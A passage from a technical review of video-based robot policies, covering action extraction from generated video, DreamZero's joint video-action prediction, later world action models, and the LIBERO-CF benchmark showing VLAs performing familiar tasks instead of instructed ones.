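Small tracking errors matter a good deal at low resolution. If a camera has a focal length of f pixels and an object is at distance Z, a tracking error of e pixels becomes a sideways error of Ze/f. When Z is 1 metre and f is 100 pixels, an error of one pixel becomes an error of one centimetre. Ko and colleagues found that flow errors were the main cause of failure in Meta-world. *Learning Skills from Action-Free Videos* (2025) describes a compromise that replaces the geometric calculation with a small network trained on a few labelled videos.

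The system of Patel and colleagues tracks the whole object instead of separate pixels. It estimates the depth of every generated frame and uses a 3D model of the object to find its position and orientation. Once the robot has grasped the object, the system assumes that the two move together:

$$T_t^{\text{gripper}}=T_t^{\text{object}}\,G$$

where G is the gripper's pose relative to the object at the moment of the grasp. Using another robot requires only a new G. But someone must first record the object from all sides to build the 3D model.

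| Method | What it requires | When it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse dynamics model | Recordings with actions from each robot | The video shows movements or views unlike the recordings |
| Optical flow (AVDC) | Depth in the opening frame, the object's outline, a rigid object and a grasping routine | The arm hides the object, the light changes quickly or the object moves far between frames |
| Object tracking | A 3D model, estimated depth in every frame and a firm grasp | The depth estimate is wrong or the object slips |

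Recovering an object's motion also usually requires a fixed camera. *Robotic Video World Models* notes that generators often move the camera even when the prompt forbids it, because many training videos contain camera movement. The camera's motion can then appear in the calculation as motion of the object.

Patel and colleagues compared five ways of extracting motion from the same generated videos. Object tracking succeeded in 85.0% of trials, tracking scattered points in 67.5%, a 3D feature field in 35.0% and AVDC's optical flow in 32.5%. Predicting the motion from only the first and last frames succeeded in 7.5%. They removed learned policies from some of the competing systems, so these figures compare extraction methods rather than the original systems. They didn't test an inverse dynamics model.

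### Separating video errors from action errors

Suppose a robot picks up the wrong cup. The generator may have drawn a hand reaching for that cup, or it may have drawn the right one and the action model may have sent the arm a few centimetres to the side. Let v be the share of videos that show the right task, and a the share of those videos that the robot carries out successfully. If a wrong video never leads to success, the overall success rate is

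$$s=v\cdot a$$

A success rate of 40% could come from v = 0.5 and a = 0.8, or from v = 0.8 and a = 0.5. In 100 trials, the first system has 50 wrong videos and 10 execution failures, while the second has 20 wrong videos and 40 execution failures. Perfect execution would raise success to 50% for the first system and 80% for the second. The UniPi paper reports only the product s for its simulated experiments, and its experiment with real video gives only an estimate of v.

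To separate the errors, researchers can first check whether each generated video follows the instruction, before the robot moves. They can then give the action model a real video of a successful attempt from the same starting scene. If the robot still fails, the fault lies in recovering or executing the actions. Replaying the actions recorded during that attempt shows whether the robot can execute them. If the robot succeeds with the real video but fails with a generated one that looked correct, the generated video probably contains a defect they missed, such as a distorted hand.

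Patel and colleagues came close to running this test. When GPT-4o filtered out videos that didn't follow the command, their robot succeeded in 85% of 40 trials, about as often as with videos of real people. One of the six failures was a slipping object, and the researchers attributed the other five to wrong depth estimates. Without the filter, success fell to 52.5%. On average, 62% of the generator's videos passed the filter, so the formula gives 0.62 · 0.85, or about 53%. The agreement is partly luck, because each task had only ten trials and the filter sometimes rejects usable videos, but it supports treating the two errors separately.

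Another approach keeps the generator and changes the action model. *StableIDM* (2026) reports a grasp success rate of 53.8% with its own inverse dynamics model and 42.3% with the best alternative, so at least some of the alternative's failures came from the actions it recovered. In examples from *PoseDiff* (2025), two of three action models clearly departed from the motion in the same generated video. *ExoActor* (2026) describes videos that correctly showed a vertical grasp on a bottle, but the system often recovered a horizontal wrist from them.

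Which error is more common depends on the system and on how researchers count. Zhang and colleagues examined 28 failures in 90 simulated trials with distracting objects and attributed 21 to the video, 1 to the approach and 6 to the interaction with the object. However, π0.5 did the grasping in those trials. When the robot relied on decoded actions in the same settings, it failed in 89 of 90 trials, and wrong videos are unlikely to account for most of those failures.

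*NovaPlan* (2026) assigns each failure to the first stage whose output the next stage can't use. The highest failure rates were 20.0% for 3D tracking and 12.9% for depth estimation. The system generates several videos, and the paper counts a video failure only if none is feasible, so the video failure rate understates how often a single video is infeasible. For irregular assembly parts, only 33 of 104 individual videos were physically feasible.

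Some errors in the generated video can also look like errors in the inverse dynamics model. In examples from *EVA* (2026), visual defects coincided with sudden changes in the decoded commands, especially for the gripper. *EVA* uses the inverse dynamics model to reward the generator for videos that a robot can execute. This could reduce such defects, but a clean video of the wrong task might still earn a high reward.

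### Executing a plan without new observations

In every experiment, UniPi executed its whole plan without taking another image, to save computation. If a block slips or the arm knocks it aside, the remaining actions don't change. UniPi's actions are target positions for the joints, which can't correct for a moved block but do keep an arm error at one step from automatically carrying over to the next. In a system that decodes changes in position, a constant error of 2 millimetres per step would grow to 4 centimetres after 20 steps.

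Ko and colleagues had AVDC generate a new video from the current image whenever the robot had barely moved for 15 steps and had not completed the task. Across six of their Meta-world tasks, this raised the average success rate from 23% to 50%. Some of the gain may come from the extra attempts rather than the new images.

Frequent replanning is slow. Du and colleagues reported that a highly realistic video could take a minute to generate, so making a new one after each of 20 actions would take 20 minutes. A faster version of the generator ran 16 times as fast in early tests, which would cut the total to 75 seconds. Better generators are still slow. Zhang and colleagues needed 48.7 seconds to generate a video and another 10 to decode it. *Large Video Planner Enables Generalizable Robot Control* (2025) reports several minutes per plan on one graphics card.

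One compromise, used in *Visual Cue Guided Video Planning for Generalizable Robot Navigation*, is to execute a short group of actions before taking new images and generating the next video. Patel and colleagues keep the original video but track the real object during execution. If the object is more than 3 centimetres or 20 degrees off course, the robot returns to the last point it reached successfully and continues from there. This corrects for a push or a slip without generating a new video, but the robot still follows the same plan, even if that plan shows the wrong task. Generating a new video can help if the mistake happened by chance, but the new video will probably repeat the mistake if the generator consistently misreads the instruction.

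## DreamZero: predicting video and actions together

UniPi passes a finished video to a separate action model, and either model can make errors. DreamZero, which NVIDIA presented in February 2026, uses one network to generate the video and the matching actions together. Its developers call this kind of robot policy a world action model. In their tests on real robots, DreamZero made about twice as much progress on most tasks as the best vision-language-action model (VLA). *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) also claims that most of DreamZero's failures begin in the video, which the robot then carries out faithfully. If that is right, better video generators should lead directly to better robots. But the paper offers little evidence for this, and results from later models suggest that the link between video quality and robot performance is weaker.

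### One network, two outputs

DreamZero is built on Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter diffusion model that generates video from an image and text. DreamZero takes as input the instruction, recent camera images and the robot's current joint positions. If the robot has several cameras, DreamZero joins their images into a single frame. Ye and colleagues added only small networks for reading joint positions and handling actions, because they wanted to preserve what Wan2.1 had learned from web videos.

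Let o stand for camera images, a for actions, c for the instruction and q for the joint positions. At time l, the model predicts the next H steps of video and actions:

$$p(o_{l:l+H},a_{l:l+H}\mid o_{0:l},c,q_l)=p(o_{l:l+H}\mid o_{0:l},c,q_l)\;p(a_{l:l+H}\mid o_{0:l+H},q_l)$$

The first factor on the right is a video model and the second is an inverse dynamics model. UniPi has a separate network for each, while DreamZero trains one network for both. The second factor doesn't contain the instruction, so the formula assumes that the instruction has no further effect on the actions once the video is fixed. But DreamZero's network receives the instruction while it computes the actions, so its design doesn't guarantee that this assumption holds.

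Training uses flow matching, a close relative of the noise-prediction method from the background section. The computer takes a clean piece of video z₁ and the matching actions a₁, and mixes both with random noise, z₀ and a₀:

$$z_t=t\,z_1+(1-t)\,z_0,\qquad a_t=t\,a_1+(1-t)\,a_0$$

Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean). The network learns to predict the differences z₁ − z₀ and a₁ − a₀, which point from the noise to the clean data. Suppose one value in the video should be 0.8 and its noise is −0.2. At t = 0.25 the mixture is 0.05, and the correct prediction is 1.0. Moving the remaining 0.75 of the way gives 0.05 + 0.75·1.0 = 0.8. The network's predictions are imperfect, so it takes several smaller steps and predicts again at each one.

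Video and actions share the same t, so the model denoises them together. Ye and colleagues chose a shared t because it made early training faster.

### Real frames replace predicted ones

DreamZero predicts video and actions in chunks of 1.6 seconds. For the two-armed AgiBot G1 robot, each chunk contains 48 actions, at 30 per second, and the corresponding video, at 5 frames per second. The model predicts each chunk from the ones before it, using up to 6.6 seconds of history.

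An ordinary video generator that works this way builds each chunk on frames it generated itself. If it draws a cup 1 centimetre too far to the left in every chunk, the cup could be 10 centimetres out of place after ten chunks, or 16 seconds. DreamZero avoids this buildup by replacing the predicted frames in the model's memory with real ones from the robot's camera once the robot has carried out some actions. The next prediction starts with the cup where it actually is, so the error stays at about 1 centimetre.

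This correction updates only the model's record of the scene. If the robot has knocked the cup over, the next chunk starts with the cup on its side, and the training data may contain few examples of recovering from that. New frames also don't change how the model interprets the instruction, so it can make the same mistake about the task in every chunk.

### From 5.7 seconds to 150 milliseconds

Without optimisation, DreamZero needs about 5.7 seconds on one graphics processor to compute a chunk of actions that lasts 1.6 seconds. A robot that waited for each chunk would stand still more than three quarters of the time. The first change was to let the robot keep following the latest available chunk while the model computes the next one from the latest images. Each new chunk must then arrive before the old one runs out, and Ye and colleagues aimed to compute each one in about 200 milliseconds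 so that the robot could also react to changes.

Several changes made the computation itself faster. Classifier-free guidance runs the network once with the text and once without it, so the researchers gave each run its own processor. They also reused the network's last prediction whenever successive predictions pointed in nearly the same direction (measured by cosine similarity), which cut full denoising steps from 16 to 4. Compiled code, lower numerical precision and newer hardware brought the time down to about 350 milliseconds.

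The last improvement, DreamZero-Flash, uses a single denoising step. After one step the video is still mostly noise, and the standard model has learned to predict clean actions only alongside nearly clean video. Flash training therefore adds more noise to the video than to the actions, so the network learns to predict actions from noisy video. The video's t averages 0.125 during this training, while the actions' t still averages 0.5. Predicting a chunk then takes 150 milliseconds, 38 times faster than before the improvements, which allows about seven new predictions per second.

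The paper's test of Flash doesn't establish the introduction's claim that the 38-fold speed-up doesn't reduce performance. When clearing a table, the four-step model completed 83% of the task on average, the same model with one step completed 52%, and Flash completed 74%. With ten trials each, the 9-point drop from the four-step model to Flash could be due to chance, but the true drop could also be larger. The speed also depends on two NVIDIA GB200 processors, whereas current VLAs can run at more than 20 predictions per second on consumer hardware, according to Ye and colleagues.

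### New rooms, new objects and new verbs

For the AgiBot, the researchers collected about 500 hours of recordings in 22 places, including homes, shops and offices, with people controlling the robot remotely. They wanted variety, so they retired a task once it had appeared in 50 episodes and encouraged the operators to invent others. For the one-armed Franka robot, they used DROID, a public dataset. They trained a separate model for each robot.

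The researchers compared DreamZero with two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's own GR00T N1.6, each in two versions. One version started from a vision-language model with no robot training, and the other had already learned from thousands of hours of robot data. Both then trained on the same recordings as DreamZero. The researchers tested the AgiBot models with unfamiliar objects in a different geographic location from where they had collected the data.

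The table shows average task progress, which gives partial credit for completing some of a task.

| Test | Trials per model | DreamZero | Best pretrained VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, ten familiar tasks | 80 | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| AgiBot, ten new tasks | 80 | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Franka, 20 tasks with new verbs | 40 | 49% | 33% |

On the AgiBot, the VLAs without earlier robot training made almost no progress. The familiar tasks included picking up fruit, wiping up spills and folding shirts, and the new ones included ironing, painting, shaking hands and untying shoelaces. DreamZero did best at taking a hat off a mannequin (85.7%) and scored 59.2% on shaking hands.

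Partial credit makes both kinds of model look more capable than they are. On the Franka's new tasks, DreamZero fully succeeded in 9 of 40 trials (22.5%), GR00T in 5 (12.5%) and π0.5 in 3 (7.5%). Differences that small could be due to chance. The pretrained VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction, which earned them some of their partial credit.

Some "new" tasks are also newer than others. Ye and colleagues define a task by its motion and type of object, so folding a map counts as new even though the robot had practised folding shirts. A task missing from the robot data may also be common in the web videos used to train Wan2.1, so the model may have seen many examples of ironing. Video models are supposed to benefit from this exposure.

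The prompts also helped by describing the movements. One prompt for the shoelace task included instructions to grasp both loops and move the arms apart "in synchronized, opposing directions", and many other prompts specified which arm to use. The results therefore show that DreamZero can carry out a described movement it never practised, but they are weaker evidence about whether a short command such as "untie the shoelace" would be enough.

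The researchers also trained the models further on three specific tasks and ran ten trials of each. DreamZero was clearly better at packing fruit into a bag and about equal to the best VLA at folding shirts and clearing tables. So its advantage shrank on some tasks when all the models had many hours of relevant training.

### Learning from other bodies

A video contains no motor commands, but it can still train the part of DreamZero that predicts what happens next. The researchers recorded nine of the ten new tasks, eight times each, in two ways. One set, 12 minutes in total, showed people from a first-person view. The other, 20 minutes in total, showed a different two-armed robot, the YAM. They then continued training DreamZero on an equal mix of these videos and its original data, without any actions for the new videos.

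Average progress on the nine tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3% with the human videos and to 55.4% with the robot videos. The standard errors are large, between 7.6 and 10.4 percentage points, so neither gain is certain. Also, no control model received the extra training without the new videos. If the gains are real, they are useful because a person can record such a video in seconds. But the videos showed the same tasks as the test, so the tasks no longer count as unseen, and the experiment measures how well DreamZero learns from a demonstration.

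The researchers also moved DreamZero to the YAM itself. They trained it on about 30 minutes of what they call play data, 55 recordings of 11 tasks, this time with actions. The robot could then pick up and place objects that weren't in those recordings, such as pumpkins and teddy bears, when told to, though Ye and colleagues don't give a success rate. They suggest that the model has to learn only how the new robot's movements correspond to a video, because it can already predict how objects behave. The YAM and the AgiBot also look alike, with two arms and simple grippers. A robot with a very different body would probably need more data.

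### Model size, variety and architecture

To find out what made the difference, the researchers trained smaller-scale versions and tested them on easy pick-and-place tasks. The ± figures are standard errors.

| Model | Parameters | Data | Task progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamZero | 14 billion | Varied | 50% ± 6.3 |
| DreamZero | 14 billion | Repetitive | 33% ± 4.2 |
| DreamZero | 5 billion | Varied | 21% ± 4.2 |
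| DreamZero, bidirectional | 14 billion | Varied | 50% ± 14.4 |
| VLA | 5 billion | Varied | 0% |
| VLA | 14 billion | Varied | 0% |

Both datasets contained 500 hours, but the repetitive one covered only 70 tasks, with many similar demonstrations of each. Ye and colleagues think variety matters because the model has to learn which actions fit which videos in many different situations. Model size had a larger effect. The 5-billion-parameter model more often generated video that made no physical sense, and the robot's actions then went wrong too.

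The VLAs scored zero at both sizes, so DreamZero's lead isn't simply due to having more parameters. They often hovered near an object without touching it. This training setup may not have suited them, since they scored zero even on easy tasks, while the pretrained VLAs in the main tests did make progress.

The bidirectional version generates a whole stretch of video at once, so early frames can depend on later ones. It scored the same as the version that works forwards in time, though with a much larger margin of error. The forward version moved more smoothly and ran three to four times as fast. It also matches movements to the text better. A caption such as "put the black objects into the drawer" describes a whole task, while a short clip may show only the hand reaching out. Training on such clips teaches the bidirectional model to connect the words with movements that don't match them.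 Speeding up the video until the whole task fits would solve this, but the frames would then no longer match the robot's actions in time. DreamZero can keep the normal speed because the earlier frames in its memory show how far the task has progressed.

### Does a failed trial begin with a wrong video?

Ye and colleagues show two failed trials. In the first, the AgiBot was supposed to pick up a marker and draw a line on a whiteboard. The generated video showed it passing the marker from one hand to the other, and the robot did the same. In the second, the Franka had to open an oven before putting bread in. The video showed it picking up the bread first, so it reached the oven with its only gripper full and got stuck.

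Both robots accurately carried out a wrong video. But the paper doesn't report how often this happened, and two selected examples can't show that wrong videos explain most failures. In the formula used for UniPi, s = v·a, the claim is that a, the share of correct videos the robot carries out successfully, is close to 1.

Even perfect agreement between the video and the actions would not show which one depends on the other. The same network produces both from the same instruction, so an error in interpreting the instruction could cause the same mistake in both. A direct test would replace the generated video with a video of the correct task and check whether the actions change.

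Both examples also involve the wrong task rather than poor images. A sharper video of the robot picking up bread would not have opened the oven. Flash provides some evidence that image quality matters less than one might expect. Its single denoising step severely degrades video quality, according to *Action Images* (Zhen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), yet the robot still cleared most of the table. The network seems to contain the information needed for the actions well before the picture is clear.

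A robot that acts on an unfinished video also gives people less to check. With GenRL or RLZero, a user can look at the target before the agent moves. A user could in principle check a finished DreamZero video too, but it covers only 1.6 seconds, and the robot doesn't wait for approval. It isn't known whether such videos would give useful warnings. *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) tested whether a generated video helps predict manipulation errors better than the current scene and planned actions alone. It found no measurable benefit, but two vision-language models labelled the videos, and their labels were too unreliable to settle the question.

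### Action Images, LingBot-VA 2.0 and FLUX-mimic

Three later systems each address a different shortcoming of video models. Zhen and colleagues argue that a model can generate convincing videos and still act poorly because it has to express its actions as abstract numbers unrelated to pictures. Their system draws the actions instead. It marks three points on the robot's gripper, which together give its position and orientation, and shows them as coloured spots in each camera's view. The brightness of the background in one colour channel indicates how far the gripper is open. A video model can generate these images like any others. To recover the movement, the computer finds each spot in one view, follows the line of sight from that camera, and picks the point on the line that best matches the second view.

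Without task-specific training, this method did better on average than the alternatives on nine tasks. It succeeded in 39% of trials on four simulated tasks and 26% on five real ones, compared with 15% and 1% for π0.5. The tests favoured systems that plan far ahead, because each model had to predict the whole movement at once and couldn't correct it with new images.

Two other video-based methods, TesserAct and Cosmos-Policy, started from the same video generator as Action Images and were trained on the same data, but neither succeeded once on the real tasks. A good video generator therefore isn't enough, and how the model represents actions can determine whether the robot does anything useful. On simulated tasks from the training data, Action Images averaged 20.6%, no better than TesserAct. Adding a small network that learned to decode the actions raised this to 36.7%, so at least some of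 the earlier failures probably came from recovering the actions rather than from the video.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control*, go further and argue that a generator built for making films is the wrong starting point, because it learns to reproduce appearances, including many details that don't matter for control. Neighbouring chunks of video also look so similar that a model can do well in training by copying the previous chunk. Their model, LingBot-VA 2.0, is trained from scratch to predict forwards in time, including the next chunk and up to three after it. It also learns from videos without recorded actions. One network compresses the change between two frames into a short code, and another reconstructs the second frame from the first frame and the code. The code is too short to hold a whole picture, so it mostly records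 what changed, which is often the effect of an action.

LingBot-VA 2.0 also accounts for how the scene changes while the robot moves and the model computes the next chunk. It predicts what the scene will look like after the current actions and plans from there. When the real images arrive, they replace this prediction, much as in DreamZero.

On RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, LingBot-VA 2.0 succeeded 93.6% of the time and π0.5 79.8%. The predecessor of LingBot-VA 2.0, which Zhang and colleagues had adapted from an ordinary video generator, already reached 92.2%, so training 2.0 from scratch added little, at least on this benchmark. The researchers report larger improvements on four real-world tasks.

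FLUX-mimic uses a general video generator but also trains it on footage of the work the robot will do. *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (Chisari, Charalambous and colleagues, 2026) tested it on car-factory tasks such as clipping a cable to a door panel. On a robot with humanlike hands, FLUX-mimic succeeded in 82.8% of trials and π0.5 in 27.6%. On a robot with simple grippers, which π0.5's earlier training had included, both reached 60%. FLUX-mimic's video model had also been trained on recordings of the test tasks before policy training began. The results therefore reflect differences in relevant training data as much as any general difference between video models and VLAs.

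FLUX-mimic had a larger advantage over π0.5 when there were few demonstrations. With one hour of recorded demonstrations of sorting foam parts, it succeeded in 45% of trials, compared with 2.5% for π0.5. With 32 hours, the success rates were 92.5% and 82.5%.

Chisari and colleagues also tested what predicting video contributes. On the foam task, the policy succeeded in all 20 trials when it kept predicting video during training, and in 13 of 20 when it learned only actions. In use, though, FLUX-mimic runs only one denoising step on the video and never finishes it. The researchers cite a similar result for another model, Fast-WAM, whose performance dropped more without video prediction in training than without it in use. These results support a modified version of DreamZero's claim, that learning to predict video improves a policy but the robot doesn't need a good video when it acts.

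### Do these models follow instructions better than VLAs?

There are reasons to expect the opposite. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, reports the argument that the two types of model inherit different strengths. A VLA starts from a model that has learned what words and objects mean, but it learns physics only from robot actions. A world action model starts from a video generator, which has learned how things move but was not trained to interpret instructions or reason in words. DreamZero's two published failures fit this description, since in both the movements were plausible but the task was wrong.

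*OpenWAM* (2026) compared published results on several benchmarks and found no substantial overall gap between world action models and VLAs. World action models did better under conditions like those in training, while VLAs did better under unfamiliar ones, where the world action model introduced in the paper also fell clearly behind. This contradicts the pattern in DreamZero's own tests. Training data may explain the difference. *OpenWAM* concludes that enough varied data can make up for the weakness of either type, and the models on public leaderboards were trained on very different data.

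One comparison isolates changes to the wording. LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark, changes one aspect of familiar tasks at a time, and *Faster-WAM* (2026) lists results that it took from other papers:

| Model | Type | Changed instruction | Changed background | Changed camera | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | World action model | 86.4% | 53.1% | 40.9% | 69.5% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 85.6% | 94.6% | 75.4% | 85.7% |
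| π0 | VLA | 58.8% | 81.4% | 13.8% | 53.6% |

LingBot-VA handled reworded instructions about as well as π0.5 and much better than the older π0, but it struggled with new backgrounds and camera positions. A high score on reworded instructions doesn't prove that a model follows them. If the task stays the same, a policy that ignores the text and acts only on what it sees will perform just as well after the rewording.

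A better test gives the robot a different instruction in a familiar scene, but such tests are still rare for world action models. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) notes that evaluations have focused more on whether the robot completes its task than on whether it can distinguish between instructions that call for similar behaviour. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) found differences between world action models and VLAs in simulation that success rates miss, but its evidence is correlational and doesn't establish what causes them.

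The available examples show that a model can predict video and still fail to follow its instructions. *SG-WAM* (2026) trained an ordinary world action model on DROID and gave it new instructions. In the videos it generated, the robot put a bottle on the stove instead of in the microwave, and reached for the wrong item instead of a carrot. The paper attributes these errors to the model encoding the text without reference to the scene, so that when the wording is unfamiliar, it drifts towards whatever object stands out most. Guidance that connected the text to the image corrected both examples.

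More precise instructions may also help. In *Agentic World Action Models* (2026), a planning component turns the request into code-like instructions that name a skill and the object to use it on. When the task was to leave only a mango in the left bowl, this gave the video model a more specific description than a subgoal in ordinary language. Like the stove and carrot examples, this is a comparison of selected videos, so it doesn't show how large the benefit is.

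*Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) provides stronger evidence. It found that world action models tend to carry out the instruction they know from training even when given a different one. An additional training signal raised the rate at which a model followed the new instruction from 5.1% to 65.1%. According to the paper, the network contains a weak signal for the object named in the instruction and a competing signal for the object favored in training, and the stronger of the two, usually the second, determines the action. Changing either signal inside the network, without retraining, also made the model follow instructions much more often.

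## LIBERO-CF: robots that do the familiar task instead of the instructed one

Vision-language-action models also tend to carry out the task they know from training instead of the one in the instruction. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Vision Overrides Language* with LIBERO-CF, a set of simulated tasks that gives robots new instructions in familiar scenes. π0.5, the best of the three models in their main tests, completed the new task in 13.2% of trials and the old one in 60.9%. They mainly blame the training data, in which a scene often appears with only one task, so a model can tell what to do from the image alone. Their proposed correction needs no new demonstrations and helps, but in simulation the robots still fail most of the new tasks.

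### How a VLA learns to ignore the words

A VLA learns to reproduce the actions in recordings labelled with instructions, which people usually make by operating a robot by remote control. With o for the images, c for the instruction and a for the actions, a common form of the loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\big[-\log\pi(a\mid o,c)\big]$$

This is behaviour cloning with a sentence as an extra input. OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA with 7 billion parameters, predicts the actions directly, while π0, π0.5 and DreamZero use flow matching.

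Nothing in this loss forces the network to use the words. If the recordings show a certain table only with the instruction "put the bowl on the stove", the network can learn to put the bowl on the stove whenever it receives an image of that table. *APT* (2026) calculates how little this costs. Leaving out the instruction raises the lowest achievable loss by

$$H(a\mid o)-H(a\mid o,c)\;\le\;H(c\mid o)$$

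where H measures uncertainty, and H(c|o) is how uncertain the instruction remains once the image is known. If every scene has one instruction, H(c|o) is zero and the words are worthless for training. If a scene has two tasks, one in 95% of the recordings and the other in 5%, ignoring the words costs at most 0.29 bits. If the tasks are equally common, it can cost a full bit. The bound shows only that ignoring the words can be cheap. *APT* argues that training also tends towards this solution because a policy that depends only on images is simpler.

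Fang and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour with Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(a\mid o,c)\;\propto\;P(a\mid o)\;P(c\mid a,o)$$

The first factor is a visual prior, the probability of an action given only the image. The second is a language factor, which measures how well the instruction fits that action in this scene. Suppose the prior is 0.95 for the familiar action and 0.05 for the instructed one. If the language factor is 5 times as large for the instructed action, multiplying the two factors and normalizing gives that action a probability of about 21%. The probability rises to 50% if the language factor is 19 times as large, and to about 72% if it is 50 times as large.

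A VLA doesn't compute these factors separately, so the formula describes its behaviour rather than its inner workings. Training on one task per scene strengthens the visual prior but does little to teach the network what the words mean. A strong prior would do little harm if the network had also learned to interpret instructions well.

### Removing the instruction

LIBERO is a widely used simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves objects on a table or in a kitchen. Its usual test is a poor check of whether a robot follows instructions, because the test tasks are the training tasks with slightly different starting positions (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *LIBERO-PRO*).

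Fang and colleagues ran the usual test on three VLAs fine-tuned on LIBERO, with and without the instruction. The last column gives the results without an instruction for LIBERO-Goal, the part of the benchmark where ten different tasks share one scene.

| Model | With instruction | Without instruction | Without instruction, LIBERO-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% |
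| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% |

LIBERO-Goal has ten tasks, so a robot that always did the same one would succeed 10% of the time. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 had almost exactly that success rate. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a similar pattern after replacing every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". A modified π0 succeeded in 96.2% of trials in LIBERO-Object, but only 5.4% in LIBERO-Goal.

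The ordinary π0 may score low in the table simply because it never received an empty instruction in training, so the score doesn't show that it follows instructions better than the others. When Fang and colleagues gave it a new instruction instead, it completed the old task in 45.0% of trials.

### New instructions in familiar scenes

LIBERO-CF ("CF" stands for counterfactual) has 50 feasible tasks in four suites. In CF-Spatial, the robot must handle objects that were only part of the background in training. In CF-Object, the instruction names a different target from the usual one. CF-Long requires several steps with new targets, and CF-OOD uses objects absent from the fine-tuning data. Each model attempted every task 50 times.

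Averaged over the suites, OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4% of trials and the old task in 78.6%. The figures were 9.6% and 45.0% for π0, and 13.2% and 60.9% for π0.5. The robot often performed the wrong task successfully, so most of these failures weren't due to clumsiness. π0.5 completed the new task most often on CF-Spatial, at 24.4%, and least often on CF-Object, at 5.8%.

The researchers also report a grounding rate, the share of trials in which the gripper touches the object named in the instruction. It was 4.7% for OpenVLA-OFT, 28.8% for π0 and 30.8% for π0.5. This measure helps separate choosing the wrong object from failing to handle the right one, but it counts a trial even if the gripper also touches the wrong object. On CF-Spatial, π0 touched the named object in 70.9% of trials and the familiar one in 37.1%, so it touched both in at least 8% of trials.

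To test whether the familiar object attracts the robot, Fang and colleagues removed it from the CF-Spatial scenes and kept the new instructions. Averaged over the three models, success rose from 20.0% to 40.0% and grounding from 39.0% to 64.4%. Some improvement was likely anyway, because the robot had fewer objects to choose from or bump into. OpenVLA-OFT still touched the right object in only 31.9% of trials, so the familiar object was not its only problem.

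### Counterfactual action guidance

The proposed correction, counterfactual action guidance (CAG), applies the idea of classifier-free guidance to actions. It computes one action with the instruction and one without it, and exaggerates the difference:

$$a_{\text{CAG}}=a_{\text{uncond}}+\omega\,(a_{\text{cond}}-a_{\text{uncond}})$$

Suppose the familiar cup is on the left and the instructed cup is on the right. The model would move the gripper 4 millimetres to the left without the instruction, and 1 millimetre to the left with it. The words shift the movement 3 millimetres to the right, which isn't enough to change its direction. Multiplying that shift by ω = 1.5 gives −4 + 1.5·3 = 0.5, so the gripper moves half a millimetre to the right. Setting ω to 1 gives the ordinary VLA's action, and a very large ω makes the movements inaccurate. No value of ω helps if the words don't change the action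 at all.

The training-free version runs the same VLA without the text to get the action it would take with no instruction. The other version trains a separate vision-action model on the same recordings without text. Fang and colleagues used ω = 1.5 for π0 and π0.5, and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which relies more on the image.

| Model | Guidance | Touched the named object | Completed the new task | Completed the old task |
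|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | None | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Training-free | 5.8% | 0.9% | 76.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Separate model | 11.3% | 2.1% | 41.0% |
| π0 | None | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0 | Training-free | 31.9% | 9.6% | 27.6% |
| π0 | Separate model | 37.3% | 10.4% | 25.8% |
| π0.5 | None | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| π0.5 | Training-free | 40.5% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| π0.5 | Separate model | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% |

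Guidance is much better at preventing the old task than at producing the new one. With the separate model, π0.5 completed the old task 24.7 percentage points less often and the new one 8.5 points more often. OpenVLA-OFT completed the old task 37.6 points less often and the new one only 1.7 points more often. Even in the best case, π0.5 failed nearly four out of five new tasks and still completed the old task more often than the new one. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that guidance can't create a skill the model lacks.

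They also tried the usual training method for classifier-free guidance, which trains one network with the text randomly removed. This reduced π0.5's grounding rate on CF-Spatial from 39.3% to 9.5%. The researchers think training with missing instructions weakened the text's influence even further.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the π0.5 test on three of the four suites. Success rose from 12.3% to 17.9% with the training-free version and to 19.0% with the separate model, so a different group also found a benefit. But on the standard LIBERO tasks, the training-free version reduced success from 96.7% to 87.7%.

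### Tests on a real robot

Fang and colleagues then fine-tuned π0.5 for a physical Franka arm in six scenes, each with three possible tasks. One task had 20 demonstrations. The other two had one each, or none if they involved unfamiliar objects. For guidance, they used a separate vision-action model.

Over 120 trials with the less familiar instructions, guidance raised the number of successes from 46 to 73, a gain of 22.5 percentage points. The robot went for the right target in 96 trials, up from 81. The paper's average gain in success is smaller, at 17.2 points, because it includes the familiar tasks, where there was less room to improve. On those tasks, the robot succeeded in 48 of 60 trials without guidance and 52 with it, so guidance did not lower success in these tests as it did on standard LIBERO.

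The robot had the most trouble when only position distinguished the objects. In one scene with three identical cups, it had been trained to pick up the middle one. When told to take the left or right cup, it still took the middle one in 15 of 20 trials without guidance and 12 of 20 with it.

In longer tasks, the policy also tended to continue a familiar sequence. After learning to put an apple and then a banana on a tray, it was told to move only the apple. It still moved the banana in 8 of 10 trials without guidance and 3 of 10 with guidance. When it had to pour an unfamiliar drink, guidance helped it choose the right one more often, but the number of successes stayed at 8 of 20.

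Guidance increased the time to compute a group of 15 actions from 80 to about 130 milliseconds, and the separate model roughly doubled the memory required.

### Does the robot ignore the words or misuse them?

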